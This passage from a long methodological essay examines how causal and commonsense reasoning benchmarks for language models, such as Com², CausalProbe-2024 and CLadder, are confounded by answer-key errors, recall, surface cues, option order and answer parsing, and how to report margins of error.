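
Xiong and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the main part to "overthinking", meaning that a model reasons too long about a simple question and abandons the right answer. They also found that longer answers were not always more accurate, and that models they had trained on Com²-style questions did better with fewer tokens.

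These findings are compatible with overthinking but don't show that it happened. The models differ in training as well as answer length, and training in long reasoning may have damaged some of their everyday knowledge. The researchers suggest that o1-mini and QwQ are overfitted to other subjects. The models the researchers trained may have improved because they learned patterns in the answer key rather than because they wrote less.

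In another experiment, the researchers gave two general models the worked solutions, and scores rose significantly. They take this as evidence that slow, careful thinking helps. But most of the printed solutions name the right option, so the models may have copied the answer.

A better test is to vary the amount of reasoning within one model. *METER* did this by asking four general models to think step by step. All four lost accuracy on the easy discovery questions, by 1.5 to 3.7 points. On counterfactual questions, three of the four gained 0.6 to 5.3 points, and GPT-4o lost 1.2. Extra reasoning can therefore lower accuracy on easy questions, but by less than Open-O1's 7.7-point deficit on the main part of Com².

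*METER* also includes two versions of Qwen3-Next, one trained to reason at length and one not. The reasoning version led by 0.8 points on discovery, 2.4 on intervention and 6.1 on counterfactuals. Xiong and colleagues expected this pattern, which appears here in a test where the passage and answer format stay the same.

### CausalProbe's easy and hard versions

Chi and colleagues kept more things constant between the two tiers of CausalProbe-2024. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write both tiers from the same news articles, with one right option per question, and changed only the prompts.

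For the easy version, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo an example from an older collection of causal questions and asked it to write similar questions about each article. For the hard version, it first summarised the article and extracted several cause-effect pairs from the summary. It then invented false pairs and turned the true and false ones into multiple-choice questions. A model tested on the hard version therefore has to reject causal claims that sound as if they came from the article.

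The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column covers 232 hard items, out of a random sample of 260, that at least two of three volunteers answered correctly.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Hard, checked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 61.6 | 56.5 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 71.5 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.2 | 67.1 | 69.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75.8 | 69.2 | 73.3 |

All four models score 5 to 7 points lower on the hard version, so the label is accurate for them. The false pairs are a likely reason, but not the only possible one. The new prompt also changed the questions and right answers, and each extra stage gave GPT-3.5 Turbo another chance to make a mistake.

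The checked items suggest that mistakes may lower scores on the hard version. Claude 3 Opus scored 4 points higher on them than on the full hard version, which would leave it only 2.5 points below its easy score. The comparison is rough because 232 items give a margin of error of about 6 points, and nobody filtered the easy version the same way. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models' poor results are mainly due to limited causal reasoning. Human scores give this some support, since the 17 candidates who answered 20 hard questions before the volunteers were chosen averaged 87%.

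To isolate the effect of the false pairs, the researchers could have kept each easy question and its right answer and replaced only the wrong options.

### Changing one thing at a time

A clean difficulty tier starts with a set of ordinary questions and changes one feature of each. Suppose a short passage says that a woman forgot to charge her phone last night, her alarm did not ring and she missed her train. The base question asks what will most likely happen tomorrow if she charges the phone tonight, and the right option is "she is on time for her train". A test maker could then write these versions:

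| What changes | New version |
|---|---|
| Rung of the ladder | What would most likely have happened this morning if she had charged the phone last night? |
| Length | The same question, after ten extra sentences about her flat and her job |
| Wrong options | The same question, with wrong options that are closer to the truth |
| Answer format | The same question, with a second right option and an instruction to choose all that apply |

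The counterfactual version can keep the same options, changing only their tense. If accuracy then falls, the change of rung is a much more likely reason than it is in Com², where the topic, options and source also change. The same method would help explain Open-O1's lead on the detective stories. Xiong and colleagues could remove all but one of the correct options from each hard decision question and check whether Open-O1 still leads.

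Benchmark designers should also test every version on people, in case a change has only made the question unclear. Each person should see only one version of an item, because the answer to one may give away the answer to another.

Comparing versions of the same item also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 base questions correctly and 370 of the altered versions. It misses the altered versions of 50 questions it had answered correctly, and correctly answers those of 20 it had missed. Its accuracy drops by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. If the two sets of 500 questions were unrelated, the margin for the same drop would be about 5 points.

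Once test makers know the effect of each change, they can combine two of them, such as a long passage and close wrong options, to see whether the combination is harder than the separate effects would suggest. They should also name each tier after what they changed, such as "long passages" or "close wrong options". Readers can then see which change a lower score reflects, and the name stays accurate even if the next generation of models answers the questions easily.

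## Telling reasoning from recall and surface cues

A model that has read thousands of reports about crashes on icy roads can name ice as the cause of a crash by recalling that people blame ice, without reasoning about friction or braking distance. Plausible wrong options and a clear answer key don't solve this problem, because a recalled answer and a reasoned one look the same in the results.

### What recall undermines

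Defenders of the tests can reply that using causal knowledge is part of common sense. A driver who slows down on a frosty morning rarely works out the physics. She knows ice is slippery because somebody told her or she once skidded, and nobody would say she lacks common sense. On this view, a model that recalls the same fact has passed a fair test of everyday knowledge.

The reply is sound if the claim is only that a model has learned many ordinary causes and effects, but it fails for larger claims. A claim that a model can follow four causal steps, or handle a situation that nobody has described before, needs evidence that the model didn't simply recall the outcome. Predictions about new subjects need such evidence too, since a model that has memorised the causes of road accidents may be unable to predict accidents in a chemical plant.

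A model can also get the right answer without having the everyday knowledge. Its training data may contain the test items or text that answers them, which is called contamination, and the model may then remember that the answer is B. It may also rely on a surface cue, such as the giveaway words in COPA's options. A test designed to rule out remembered questions may still be answerable from remembered facts or surface cues, so test makers have to check for each of them.

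### From COPA to fresh news

Chi and colleagues argue, partly on theoretical grounds, that the models they studied mostly recall rather than reason. A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, but a sentence can mention an effect before its cause, as in "The school closed because of the rain." Chi and colleagues concede that a model may still learn the right causal link after seeing it phrased in many ways, so the theoretical argument alone is weak evidence for their claim.

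The researchers conclude that models can only retrieve causal knowledge (level-1 reasoning) and cannot work out new causal knowledge (level-2 reasoning). Their main evidence is that scores fall between COPA, whose source texts date from before 2011, and CausalProbe-H, the hard version of CausalProbe-2024, which uses news from early 2024. Claude 3 Opus scored 99.1% on COPA and 69.2% on CausalProbe-H.

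COPA and CausalProbe-H differ in format and authorship as well as in how recent their material is. A COPA question has a one-sentence premise and one wrong option, all written by people. A CausalProbe-H question has a background passage and more wrong options, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both the question and the answer key.

The models did better with the passages than without them, so the passages don't explain the drop. The extra answer options alone explain little of it. If Claude 3 Opus rejected each of three wrong options independently and as reliably as it rejected COPA's single one, it would still score about 97% (0.991³).

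Faulty or difficult questions explain more of the drop. Claude 3 Opus scored 4 points higher on the volunteer-checked questions, and people scored 98% on COPA in one study but only 87% on a sample from CausalProbe-H. If the questions account for that 11-point difference, about 19 of the 30 points that Claude 3 Opus lost remain unexplained.

Those 19 points could reflect a lack of memorised answers, but they could also reflect the false cause-effect pairs among the wrong options. Scores on two other tests fit the first explanation poorly. Chi and colleagues say that accuracy falls steadily as the source texts get newer, but three of the four models did better on CausalNet, a recent set of questions written by ChatGPT, than on e-CARE, whose source texts date from before 2020. Claude 3 Opus, for example, scored 93.3% on CausalNet and 86.1% on e-CARE.

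A fair test of whether the age of the news affects scores would change only the articles' date. GPT-3.5 Turbo could write questions from 2019 BBC and Guardian articles, using the same prompts as for the 2024 articles. If models did much better on the 2019 questions, recall would be a good explanation.

The background passages in CausalProbe-2024 are another problem, because finding a cause in a passage is level-1 reasoning by the researchers' own definition. If an article says why a factory closed, a model can copy the reason, no matter how recently the factory closed. A high score would therefore not have demonstrated level-2 reasoning, and the low scores may mean that the models had trouble with level 1 as well.

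### The Min-K% check

It is unlikely that the four models were trained on the articles themselves, because their training data ended by August 2023 and the articles begin in January 2024. But a new article can still describe a familiar kind of event, such as a pile-up on an icy motorway. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can't fully confirm that the material is unseen.

As a second check, they used Min-K% Prob, a method for detecting training data. It looks at the tokens that a model finds least likely in a text. For the lowest 20%, say, it averages the logarithms of their probabilities:

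Min-20% = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens),

where *N* is the number of tokens in that lowest 20%. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that take the model by surprise, while a text from its training data contains fewer.

The paper reports these averages with the sign reversed, as negative log-likelihoods. For LLaMA 3 8B, they are 12.2 for COPA, 13.0 for e-CARE, 9.5 for CausalNet, 7.3 for the easy version of CausalProbe and 7.8 for the hard version. Chi and colleagues state that a smaller value means fresher text and conclude that CausalProbe is the freshest.

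This is backwards, because a smaller negative log-likelihood means the model found the words more probable, which usually suggests familiar text. With natural logarithms, 12.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200,000 and 7.3 to about 1 in 1,500.

The paper's appendix contains the same mistake. It correctly states the assumption that unseen text tends to contain a few words with low probabilities, but then counts a text as unseen if its Min-K% value is above a threshold. A value above the threshold means even the least likely words were fairly probable, so the text should count as seen.

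Read correctly, the figures would mean that CausalProbe is the most familiar of these tests and e-CARE the least. That is also hard to believe, because LLaMA 3's training data ended before the articles appeared. The difference is more likely due to style, since GPT-3.5 Turbo writes predictable prose, while a short human sentence gives a model little context for guessing the next word. The Min-K% figures are therefore poor evidence of whether a test is fresh, and the publication dates are much better.

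### Surface patterns in CLadder

Test makers can avoid memorised questions by having a program generate new ones. The program for CLadder, the test of formal causal inference, fills templates with events and probabilities and calculates the yes-or-no answers.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used the program to make 9,866 new questions and found patterns that give away the answers. Many questions ask whether an action raises the chance of an outcome. Comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time, even when the question contains seven probabilities. In another type, the answer is always no if the question asks whether one thing affects another, and always yes if it asks whether one thing does not affect another.

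The researchers trained a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, on features such as a question's length, three of its probabilities and whether it contained certain words. It scored 87% after learning from other CLadder questions and their answers. Language models may also have learned from CLadder questions and answers, because the questions have been public since 2023 and copies are widespread.

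Clarke and colleagues also deleted information that a formal solution requires. Removing the background conditions, the causal graph or both lowered five leading models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without some or all of the probabilities, the models should have had to guess, but their accuracy was still 11 to 21 points above chance.

These results show that a right answer doesn't prove that a model solved the problem formally. The models weren't necessarily using learned patterns, though, because they may instead have filled a gap with a sensible guess. For example, if a question omits the causal graph but gives the chance of recovery with and without a drug, a model can still guess that the drug affects recovery.

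The researchers think learned surface patterns most likely explain high CLadder scores, but their results by question type make this less certain. The table gives percent accuracy for the random forest and for two OpenAI models from 2026, both with extended reasoning on.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 86.8 | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| Does an action change the chance of an outcome? | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
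| Does one cause of an event affect another cause of it? | 100.0 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| What would have happened, under rules without exceptions? | 48.6 | 94.0 | 93.4 |

On the counterfactual questions in the last row, the random forest did no better than guessing, so the surface features it used can't explain the two models' scores of about 94%. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored only 70.1% on these questions, which suggests that it was working out the answers when it used extended reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7% on the questions in the third row, where the wording alone gives the answer, although a model that had learned the program's patterns should have found these the easiest.

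In another experiment, GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered its accuracy to about zero. The model may have relied on surface cues, or its mental arithmetic may be unreliable. It scored 74.9% on this type of question when it answered immediately and 99.1% with extended reasoning.

The researchers also gave the models CounterBench, a similar formal test of counterfactuals from another team. The commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning scored 50.3%. The random forest scored 79.1%, and small open models the researchers had trained on CLadder scored 59% to 72%.

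Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that skill on CLadder doesn't generalise, which is true of these scores. But the result also counts against their explanation, because the random forest and the trained models show that CLadder's patterns help somewhat on CounterBench. Models that had learned those patterns should therefore have scored above chance. Prompting for a one-word answer may have hurt some models, but that is a less convincing explanation for those with extended reasoning. Human scores on the same questions would help show whether the test itself is unclear.

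### What carries over to commonsense questions

Com² doesn't use formulas, but it was built by giving gpt-4o-mini the same few prompts repeatedly. If that model tends to make right answers longer or more cautious than wrong ones, the pattern will recur throughout the test. Models couldn't have memorised new questions generated from the same prompts, but those questions would have the same pattern.

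Evaluations on Com² should therefore compare language models with a simpler model trained on the same kind of questions, as Clarke and colleagues recommend. A classifier could learn from the length of each option, its tone and the words it shares with the question. The classifier's score would be a better baseline than the 25% expected from guessing. Clarke and colleagues also suggest keeping the generating program and its questions private, so that nobody can train on them.

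The 87% figure doesn't apply to commonsense tests, because it depends on CLadder's numbers and templates. A simple classifier can compare two probabilities, but it has no commonsense knowledge, such as that a dropped hammer can break a toe. If it did well on a commonsense test, that would be even stronger evidence that the test contains surface cues.

The deletion test works poorly on commonsense questions. Removing the numbers from a CLadder question makes the calculation impossible, but a commonsense question always leaves out some information, and filling it in is part of the skill. Clarke and colleagues object to commonsense tests for this reason, saying they mix causal knowledge with causal reasoning. That description is fair, but the mixing is a fault only if someone presents the score as a measure of reasoning alone.

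### Training on Com² questions

Xiong and colleagues tried two ways to raise low scores on Com². First, they used the process behind the main part to make 8,386 more questions, about half of them direct questions and a third intervention questions. They trained two small open models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, on these questions. Scores rose significantly on the main part and much less on the detective stories. The researchers infer that models can learn complex commonsense reasoning on simpler tasks and transfer it to harder ones.

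The same pattern would appear if the models had mostly learned the conventions of the main part, such as how gpt-4o-mini words a right answer and which ending it prefers when several are plausible. Such gains can be large. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models that had scored 52% to 64% on CLadder, and all four passed 80% after 2,000 public questions and 94% after 16,000. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion. The researchers consider this more typical of learning superficial features.

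The models improved substantially on the decision questions about the detective stories, but they may mainly have learned to choose several options. That skill is useful but isn't causal reasoning, so the gains don't settle whether the models reason causally.

On the main intervention questions, the trained models did much better than models built for long reasoning, but some of that lead may come from learning to match doubtful answer keys.

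To find out what the models learned from training, the researchers could train another copy of each model on the same options and answers with the questions removed. If that copy improved nearly as much, most of the original improvement would be due to cues in the options. They could also test the trained models on questions that people wrote, where patterns typical of gpt-4o-mini would not help.

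The second remedy was to give the original two models each question's own worked solution. This raised scores on both parts of the test, but the models may only have copied the answer from the solution. The solution to the question about Sarah's ignored symptoms gives reasons against options A, B and D, which leaves only C. For the detective questions about who committed the crime, the prompt requires the solution to end with the letter and text of the right answer.

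The researchers attribute the smaller improvement on decision questions to the solutions being too long for the models to extract the key information. This suggests that the experiment tests reading more than reasoning. A better version would cut each solution off before it mentions an option. The researchers could also supply some solutions that argue for a wrong option and see how often the models follow them.

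### Paired questions with opposite answers

A test can also make recall lead to the wrong answer, as BCOPA-CE does with its paired questions about cause and effect. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) extends the idea to training.

Each pair of questions in *CausalFlip* concerns the same three events but has opposite answers. For example, one question is whether more umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no), and the other is whether the monsoon will cause both (yes). One question in each pair appears in training and the other in the test, so a model that matches the events and repeats the earlier answer will be wrong every time.

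A model could still learn that the answer to the first wording is always no, so half of the pairs reverse the answers. For example, typing practice does improve typing speed during a city's budget week, and the budget week causes neither the practice nor the improvement.

The table shows percent accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B on 1,000 test questions of each kind. For the last row, the researchers gradually stopped training the model to reproduce the reasoning steps, so that it would learn to answer without them.

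| Training | Forks | Chains | Colliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Reasoning steps gradually dropped | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

The model probably learned very little from answer-only training, since it scored about the same afterward as before. Wang, Zhu and Li attribute the poor results to reliance on matching similar questions, but a model that only did that would have scored close to 0%.

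Training on reasoning steps helped a lot, but it may have taught the model a different shortcut. The monsoon is related to both umbrellas and traffic, while a city's budget week has nothing to do with typing. If the other pairs are similar, a model could answer by checking whether all three events belong to the same topic. Replacing the budget week with a jammed office printer would make that shortcut less reliable, because a printer jam is related to office work but doesn't affect typing speed.

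The researchers also added the same irrelevant sentences before every set of reasoning steps in the training data. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 points for the model trained on full reasoning steps and by 9 for the one trained with steps gradually dropped. Irrelevant text can make training less effective in several ways, so these losses can't be attributed to reliance on wording alone.

*CausalFlip* tested training methods on one small model from 2024, so its results provide little evidence about current models. To test current models on its question pairs, researchers could skip the training and give credit only when a model answers both questions in a pair correctly. A model that guessed would then score 25%.

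### Contexts that contradict common knowledge

Test stories can also make recall misleading by giving familiar causes unfamiliar effects. GPT-4o did much worse on these stories, such as one in which losing sleep makes a woman happier, than on stories that fitted its stored knowledge.

CLadder includes one set of questions whose causal links contradict everyday expectations and another that uses nonsense words. In Clarke and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning scored 95.2% on the first set, 94.1% on the second, and 94.2% on CLadder's easy set. A model that relied on remembered facts should have done worse on both unusual sets than on the easy one.

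This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 wasn't answering these questions from everyday knowledge. It doesn't rule out reliance on surface patterns, because comparing two probabilities works just as well with nonsense words. CLadder also gives the model the causal links to follow, so it tests a different skill from Com², whose questions require the model to supply them.

### Fresh events and rare people

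Testing a model on news published after its training data ends can rule out recall of the articles, but only for a while. Models trained in 2026 may well have news from early 2024 in their training data, and CausalProbe's own questions have been public for about two years. Test makers therefore need new events for each generation of models.

To detect recall, researchers need to compare old questions with new ones. AER's questions cover events from 2016 to 2025, so researchers could ask them without the news reports and plot accuracy by event date. A sharp drop where the model's training data ends would suggest recall. A flat line would suggest that the model had inferred the causes from general knowledge, or had used cues that are equally common in old and new questions.

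Comparisons that use little-known people and places stay useful for longer. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) presents 15,000 questions about why something is or isn't so. One asks why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. One good answer is that An was born in 2003, long after Choi took office in 1979. Another is that Choi didn't become president through a public vote.

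The questions come from general rules, such as "people can't vote before they are born". A program filled in the names from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The researchers then split the questions in half by how many facts Wikidata has about the people and places in them. Both halves use the same rules, so they should require the same reasoning. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged equivalent to a listed answer.

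| Model | Well-known names | Rare names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 57.1 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 43.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4 | 39.2 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6 | 40.9 | 0.7 |

Toroghi and colleagues emphasise that every model did worse on rare names, but the differences are small. With 7,500 questions in each half, a gap of up to about 1.6 points could easily be due to chance, and the gaps for o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are within that range. Familiarity with the names therefore explains little of the models' poor performance.

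The low scores might reflect weak reasoning, missing facts, or sensible answers that aren't on the list. A model that doesn't know when An was born can't use her age as a reason. The data set includes the relevant Wikidata facts for each question, so researchers could add them to the prompt and run the test again. Errors that disappeared would have been failures of knowledge, and those that remained would be better evidence of weak reasoning once people had checked for good answers missing from the list.

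### Specialist topics

In MDC-Bench, Wang and colleagues at the Com² laboratory draw on research papers to prevent what they call "knowledge matching". They reason that models are trained on less text about specialist subjects than about everyday life and so can't answer from memory. The background passage in each question leaves out the main causal chain.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning scored 100% on COPA and 84.6% on MDC-Bench. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model, scored 98.0% and 81.4%. If the MDC-Bench questions depended on specialist knowledge, Claude should have led by much more than 3 points. The background passages may supply most of the knowledge needed, or the questions may be less specialised than their sources, as in the example about salty food and heart disease, which doesn't require medical training.

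In a harder version of the test, the model must choose the two options with the strongest causal links to the event. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell to 59.2%, and Wang and colleagues conclude that even advanced models can't fully understand deep causal relationships. But the second option marked correct comes from a chain that DeepSeek wrote as a wrong answer. In the question about cataloguing library books, for example, that option is the elimination of traditional librarian roles.

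If Claude found the best option as often as in the ordinary version, it also chose the option ranked second in the key in about 70% of those cases (59.2 ÷ 84.6), while guessing would give 33%. The remaining 30% may be failures of causal reasoning or reasonable disagreements with DeepSeek's ranking. People could rank the same options without seeing the key. If they also disagreed with DeepSeek about 30% of the time, the lower score would be no reason to think that Claude understands causes less well than they do.

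## Checking and reporting a score

Suppose a model scores 48% on a test with a sound answer key and good wrong options. If the test makers had written 500 different questions in the same way, the score would have been a little higher or lower. It might also have changed if they had shuffled the options or reworded the instructions. Anyone who wants to publish the score, or choose a model because of it, should find out how large these effects are.

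*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

### The margin of error

For questions that a model gets either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

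where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of questions. The 95% interval runs from one margin below the score to one margin above it. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, the margin is about 4.4 points. With 418 questions, the number of each type in the hard part of Com², it is about 4.8. The formula covers only luck in the choice of questions. If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, a larger test with the same error rate just measures the wrong thing more precisely.

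On the 500 transition questions in Com², 14 of the 16 models scored between 43.4% and 49.8%. Because each score is uncertain, the margin of error for the difference between two of them is about 6.2 points. Only two of the 91 pairs of these 14 models differ by that much. Qwen2.5-7B leads Marco-o1 by 6.2 points and R1-distilled by 6.4. With so many pairs, chance could easily produce two gaps of that size.

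The scores support only the rankings at the bottom, where LLaMA-3.2-1B (35.6%) did worse than all 14 other models and LLaMA-3.2-3B (40.2%) did worse than ten of them. They don't show that Qwen2.5-7B (49.8%) is better at these questions than GPT-4o (48.4%).

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. The hard part of Com² has 1,254 questions, which would give its average a margin of about 2.8 points if they were independent, but it apparently has three questions on each detective story. If a model that misread a story always missed all three, the test would be equivalent to only 418 independent questions and the margin would be 4.8 points. The actual margin is probably between the two. COLD is a more extreme case, since its 9.5 million questions are rewordings of 4,392. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622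 questions about 588 passages.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions. Model A gets 245 right (49%) and model B gets 220 right (44%).

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 200 | 45 |
| A wrong | 20 | 235 |

If we knew only the two percentages, the margin on the difference would be 6.2 points, and A's 5-point lead could be luck. But both models did equally well on 435 of the questions, so the lead depends entirely on the other 65. If the models were equally good, each of those 65 would be like a coin toss, and a split as uneven as 45 to 20 would happen only about three times in 1,000. (Statisticians call this McNemar's test.) The margin on the difference is:

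1.96 × √(45 + 20 − 25² ÷ 500) ÷ 500 ≈ 0.031.

A's lead is therefore 5 points, give or take 3.1. Pairing helps less when the models disagree more often. If A alone had been right on 120 questions and B alone on 95, the lead would still be 5 points, but the margin of error would be 5.7.

This calculation requires each model's result on each question, so benchmark makers should publish those results as well as the averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb for readers who don't have them, which is that on many tests the margin for a paired difference is about the same as the margin for a single score. For the transition questions, that would be 4.4 points instead of 6.2. By this rule, the reasoning models Open-O1, Marco-o1 and R1-distilled probably did worse than the five top scorers. But the general models they are based on lead them by only 3.2 to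 4.0 points, which is still within the 4.4-point margin.

A model can also give different answers to the same question on different runs. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this source of error. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models scoring around 50%, the smallest difference researchers can detect is about 11 points with an unpaired comparison, 8 points with a paired one, and only 2 to 4 points if they also average over repeated answers.

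### Option order and prompt wording

*A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) rotated the options so that the right answer appeared in every position and counted how often a model's choice changed. On 1,140 questions from the knowledge test MMLU, GPT-4.1 mini changed its choice at least once on 20% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23% and Llama-3.1-8B on 55%.

Accuracy doesn't reveal this instability. When the researchers told Llama to reason before answering, its accuracy rose by 6.5 points, but it still changed its choice on 53% of the questions. Its accuracy also became much more even across the four answer positions, so checking for a bias toward one answer letter would not have revealed the problem.

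Even options that a model has rejected can affect its choice. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), a study of questions with 20 options, reports that shuffling all the options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers. Shuffling only the ones the model considered very unlikely, with the serious candidates left in place, still changed 15.3%. Causal tests usually have four to six options, so the effect may be smaller there, but a tester can measure it by running the test with the options in several different orders.

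The instructions can matter more than the order. *CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) tested several prompts on its causal questions. The average score was 49% with no worked examples, 62% with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and 71% with a few examples. Examples can show a model what the test makers mean by a term, so some of the gain from adding them may come from clearer instructions. Com² (Xiong and colleagues) gave models no examples, and including some might have raised their scores.

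The usual margin of error does not account for any of this. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied systems in which one language model rates texts. After including variation from the choice of rating model and the wording of its prompt, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the true margins were two to three times as wide. A multiple-choice test has no rating model, which removes one source of error, but its makers still choose a prompt.

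### Reading the model's answer

In Com², the model is asked to write an analysis followed by a line such as "Answer: B)". Testers often use a program that searches for such a pattern, and it can miss a right answer that the model put in bold or phrased differently. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares three ways of marking the same MMLU answers from Qwen-3-32B. The model scored 79% with pattern matching, 84% when a language model marked the answers and 85% when people did. Gemma-3-27B scored higher than Qwen-3-32B with pattern matching but lower when people marked the answers.

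Such failures are uncommon on multiple-choice tests. *ABCD* (2026) reports that, for most models, about 98% of answers followed the requested format on MMLU-Pro, and *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports failure rates near zero for many medium and large models. A tester should therefore suspect a formatting failure when one score differs greatly from the rest.

One such score is Gemma2-9B's 12.0% on the main decision questions in Com², compared with 60.3% for Gemma2-27B. On the supposedly harder decision questions about detective stories, the two models scored almost the same, at 43.2% and 45.7%. A model that can work out how to prevent a jewel theft can presumably also work out that balloon pilots need training, so the 12.0% may not reflect weak commonsense reasoning.

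If unreadable answers were the only reason for the gap, the program must have failed to read about 80% of the model's answers (1 − 12.0 ÷ 60.3). Reading 50 of them would show whether that happened or the model chose too many options. The result also affects the model's overall ranking. With 60.3% on these questions, its main average would be 55.7% instead of 46.2%, close to Gemma2-27B's 57.0%. Bean and colleagues recommend testing format skills separately and letting a model retry, so that a formatting error doesn't count as a reasoning error.

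### Ranking statements by likelihood

Researchers can avoid answer formats altogether by measuring how probable a model finds each option. They turn the options into full statements, such as "The man lost his balance on the ladder, so he fell off" and "The man lost his balance on the ladder, so he climbed up it". They then calculate the perplexity of each one:

perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)),

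where *N* is the number of tokens. The statement with the lowest perplexity is the one whose words the model finds most predictable on average, and it counts as the model's answer.

*ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) used this method on a commonsense causal test. A model has to join two events with "so", "because", "then" or "after", and the correct answers come from ratings by English speakers. The five open models the researchers tested generally scored lower when asked for an answer than when the researchers ranked the statements. Asking for an answer therefore seems to underestimate models' ability.

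But those five models were all small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, September 2026) compared the two methods on 95 open models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, using about 89,000 questions from ten tests, including CommonsenseQA. Small models often did better when the researchers ranked statements, while large models did much better when asked for an answer. For models trained to follow instructions, asking became the better method at a smaller size.

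Bondielli and colleagues conclude that the two methods measure different things and are not interchangeable. When asked for an answer, a model has to compare the options and choose one, which larger and better-trained models do well. Ranking does not require the model to choose, but the result depends on wording. The difference in perplexity between a model's top two statements was usually close to zero, so a slightly unusual phrase could change which one ranked first. This could especially affect questions about unlikely events, whose right answers may be less predictable as text.

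The study leaves out reasoning models and commercial ones, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for the best current systems. In a third method, the model sees the question and all the options, and the researchers compare the probabilities of the answers. This gave results similar to asking the model. "Likelihood scoring" is therefore too vague for a report, because it could mean either likelihood method.

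### Asking the same thing in several ways

A model that understands why something happened should be able to do more than pick the cause from a list. Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to turn 1,200 questions from the hard version of CausalProbe-2024 into four tasks. Each task comes in four versions: the original, a rewording, one with an irrelevant fact added, and one with an invented name in place of a real one ("synthetica cognita" instead of "artificial intelligence"). They kept a quarter of the questions, and 8,920 remained after people checked them. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the 18 models.

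| Task | Guessing | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the right cause or effect | 25 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 95.1 |
| Does the passage contain enough information to answer? | about 50 | 82.3 | 85.5 | 71.7 | 86.7 |
| Is this causal chain correct? | about 50 | 59.5 | 56.0 | 76.8 | 50.6 |
| How sound is this conclusion? (four labels) | about 25 | 44.2 | 41.6 | 34.6 | 45.0 |

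Li and colleagues conclude that models often find the right answer while misidentifying the causal chain behind it. The low scores on the chain task fit that conclusion, but 15 of the 18 models scored between 42% and 54%, about what they would get by guessing. A model that called every chain correct would also score about 50%, however well it understood the passages. The researchers could check for this by counting how often each model said "correct".

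The wrong chains may also be too reasonable. In one, interest in artificial intelligence grows, the media cover it more, journalists write more articles, and their understanding of the technology improves. Each step is plausible, and the chain is wrong only because the answer marked correct is that the media have a greater responsibility to report accurately.

The researchers also found that models did better with invented names, which they take as a sign that real names lead models to answer from memory. For GPT-5.1, however, the whole advantage comes from the four-label task, where its score rose from about 35% to 60%. It did slightly worse with invented names on the other three tasks. If real names were the problem, removing them should have helped on those tasks too. People accepted different proportions of each group of questions, so the mix of correct labels may have changed.

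The near-perfect scores in the first row also have more than one explanation. Li and colleagues attribute them to training data, since models may by now have read the 2024 news articles. But the checkers rejected 71% of the questions in the original version of this task, partly because the options contained debatable answers, and the questions that passed are probably easier.

The design would be more informative if a model got credit for a question only when it answered every version correctly. Suppose a model scores 90% on each of four versions. It gets all four versions right for 90% of the questions if it always misses the same ones, but that figure could be as low as 60% if it misses different ones each time. Li and colleagues report only the averages, which are the same in both cases.

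### Auditing a score of 62%

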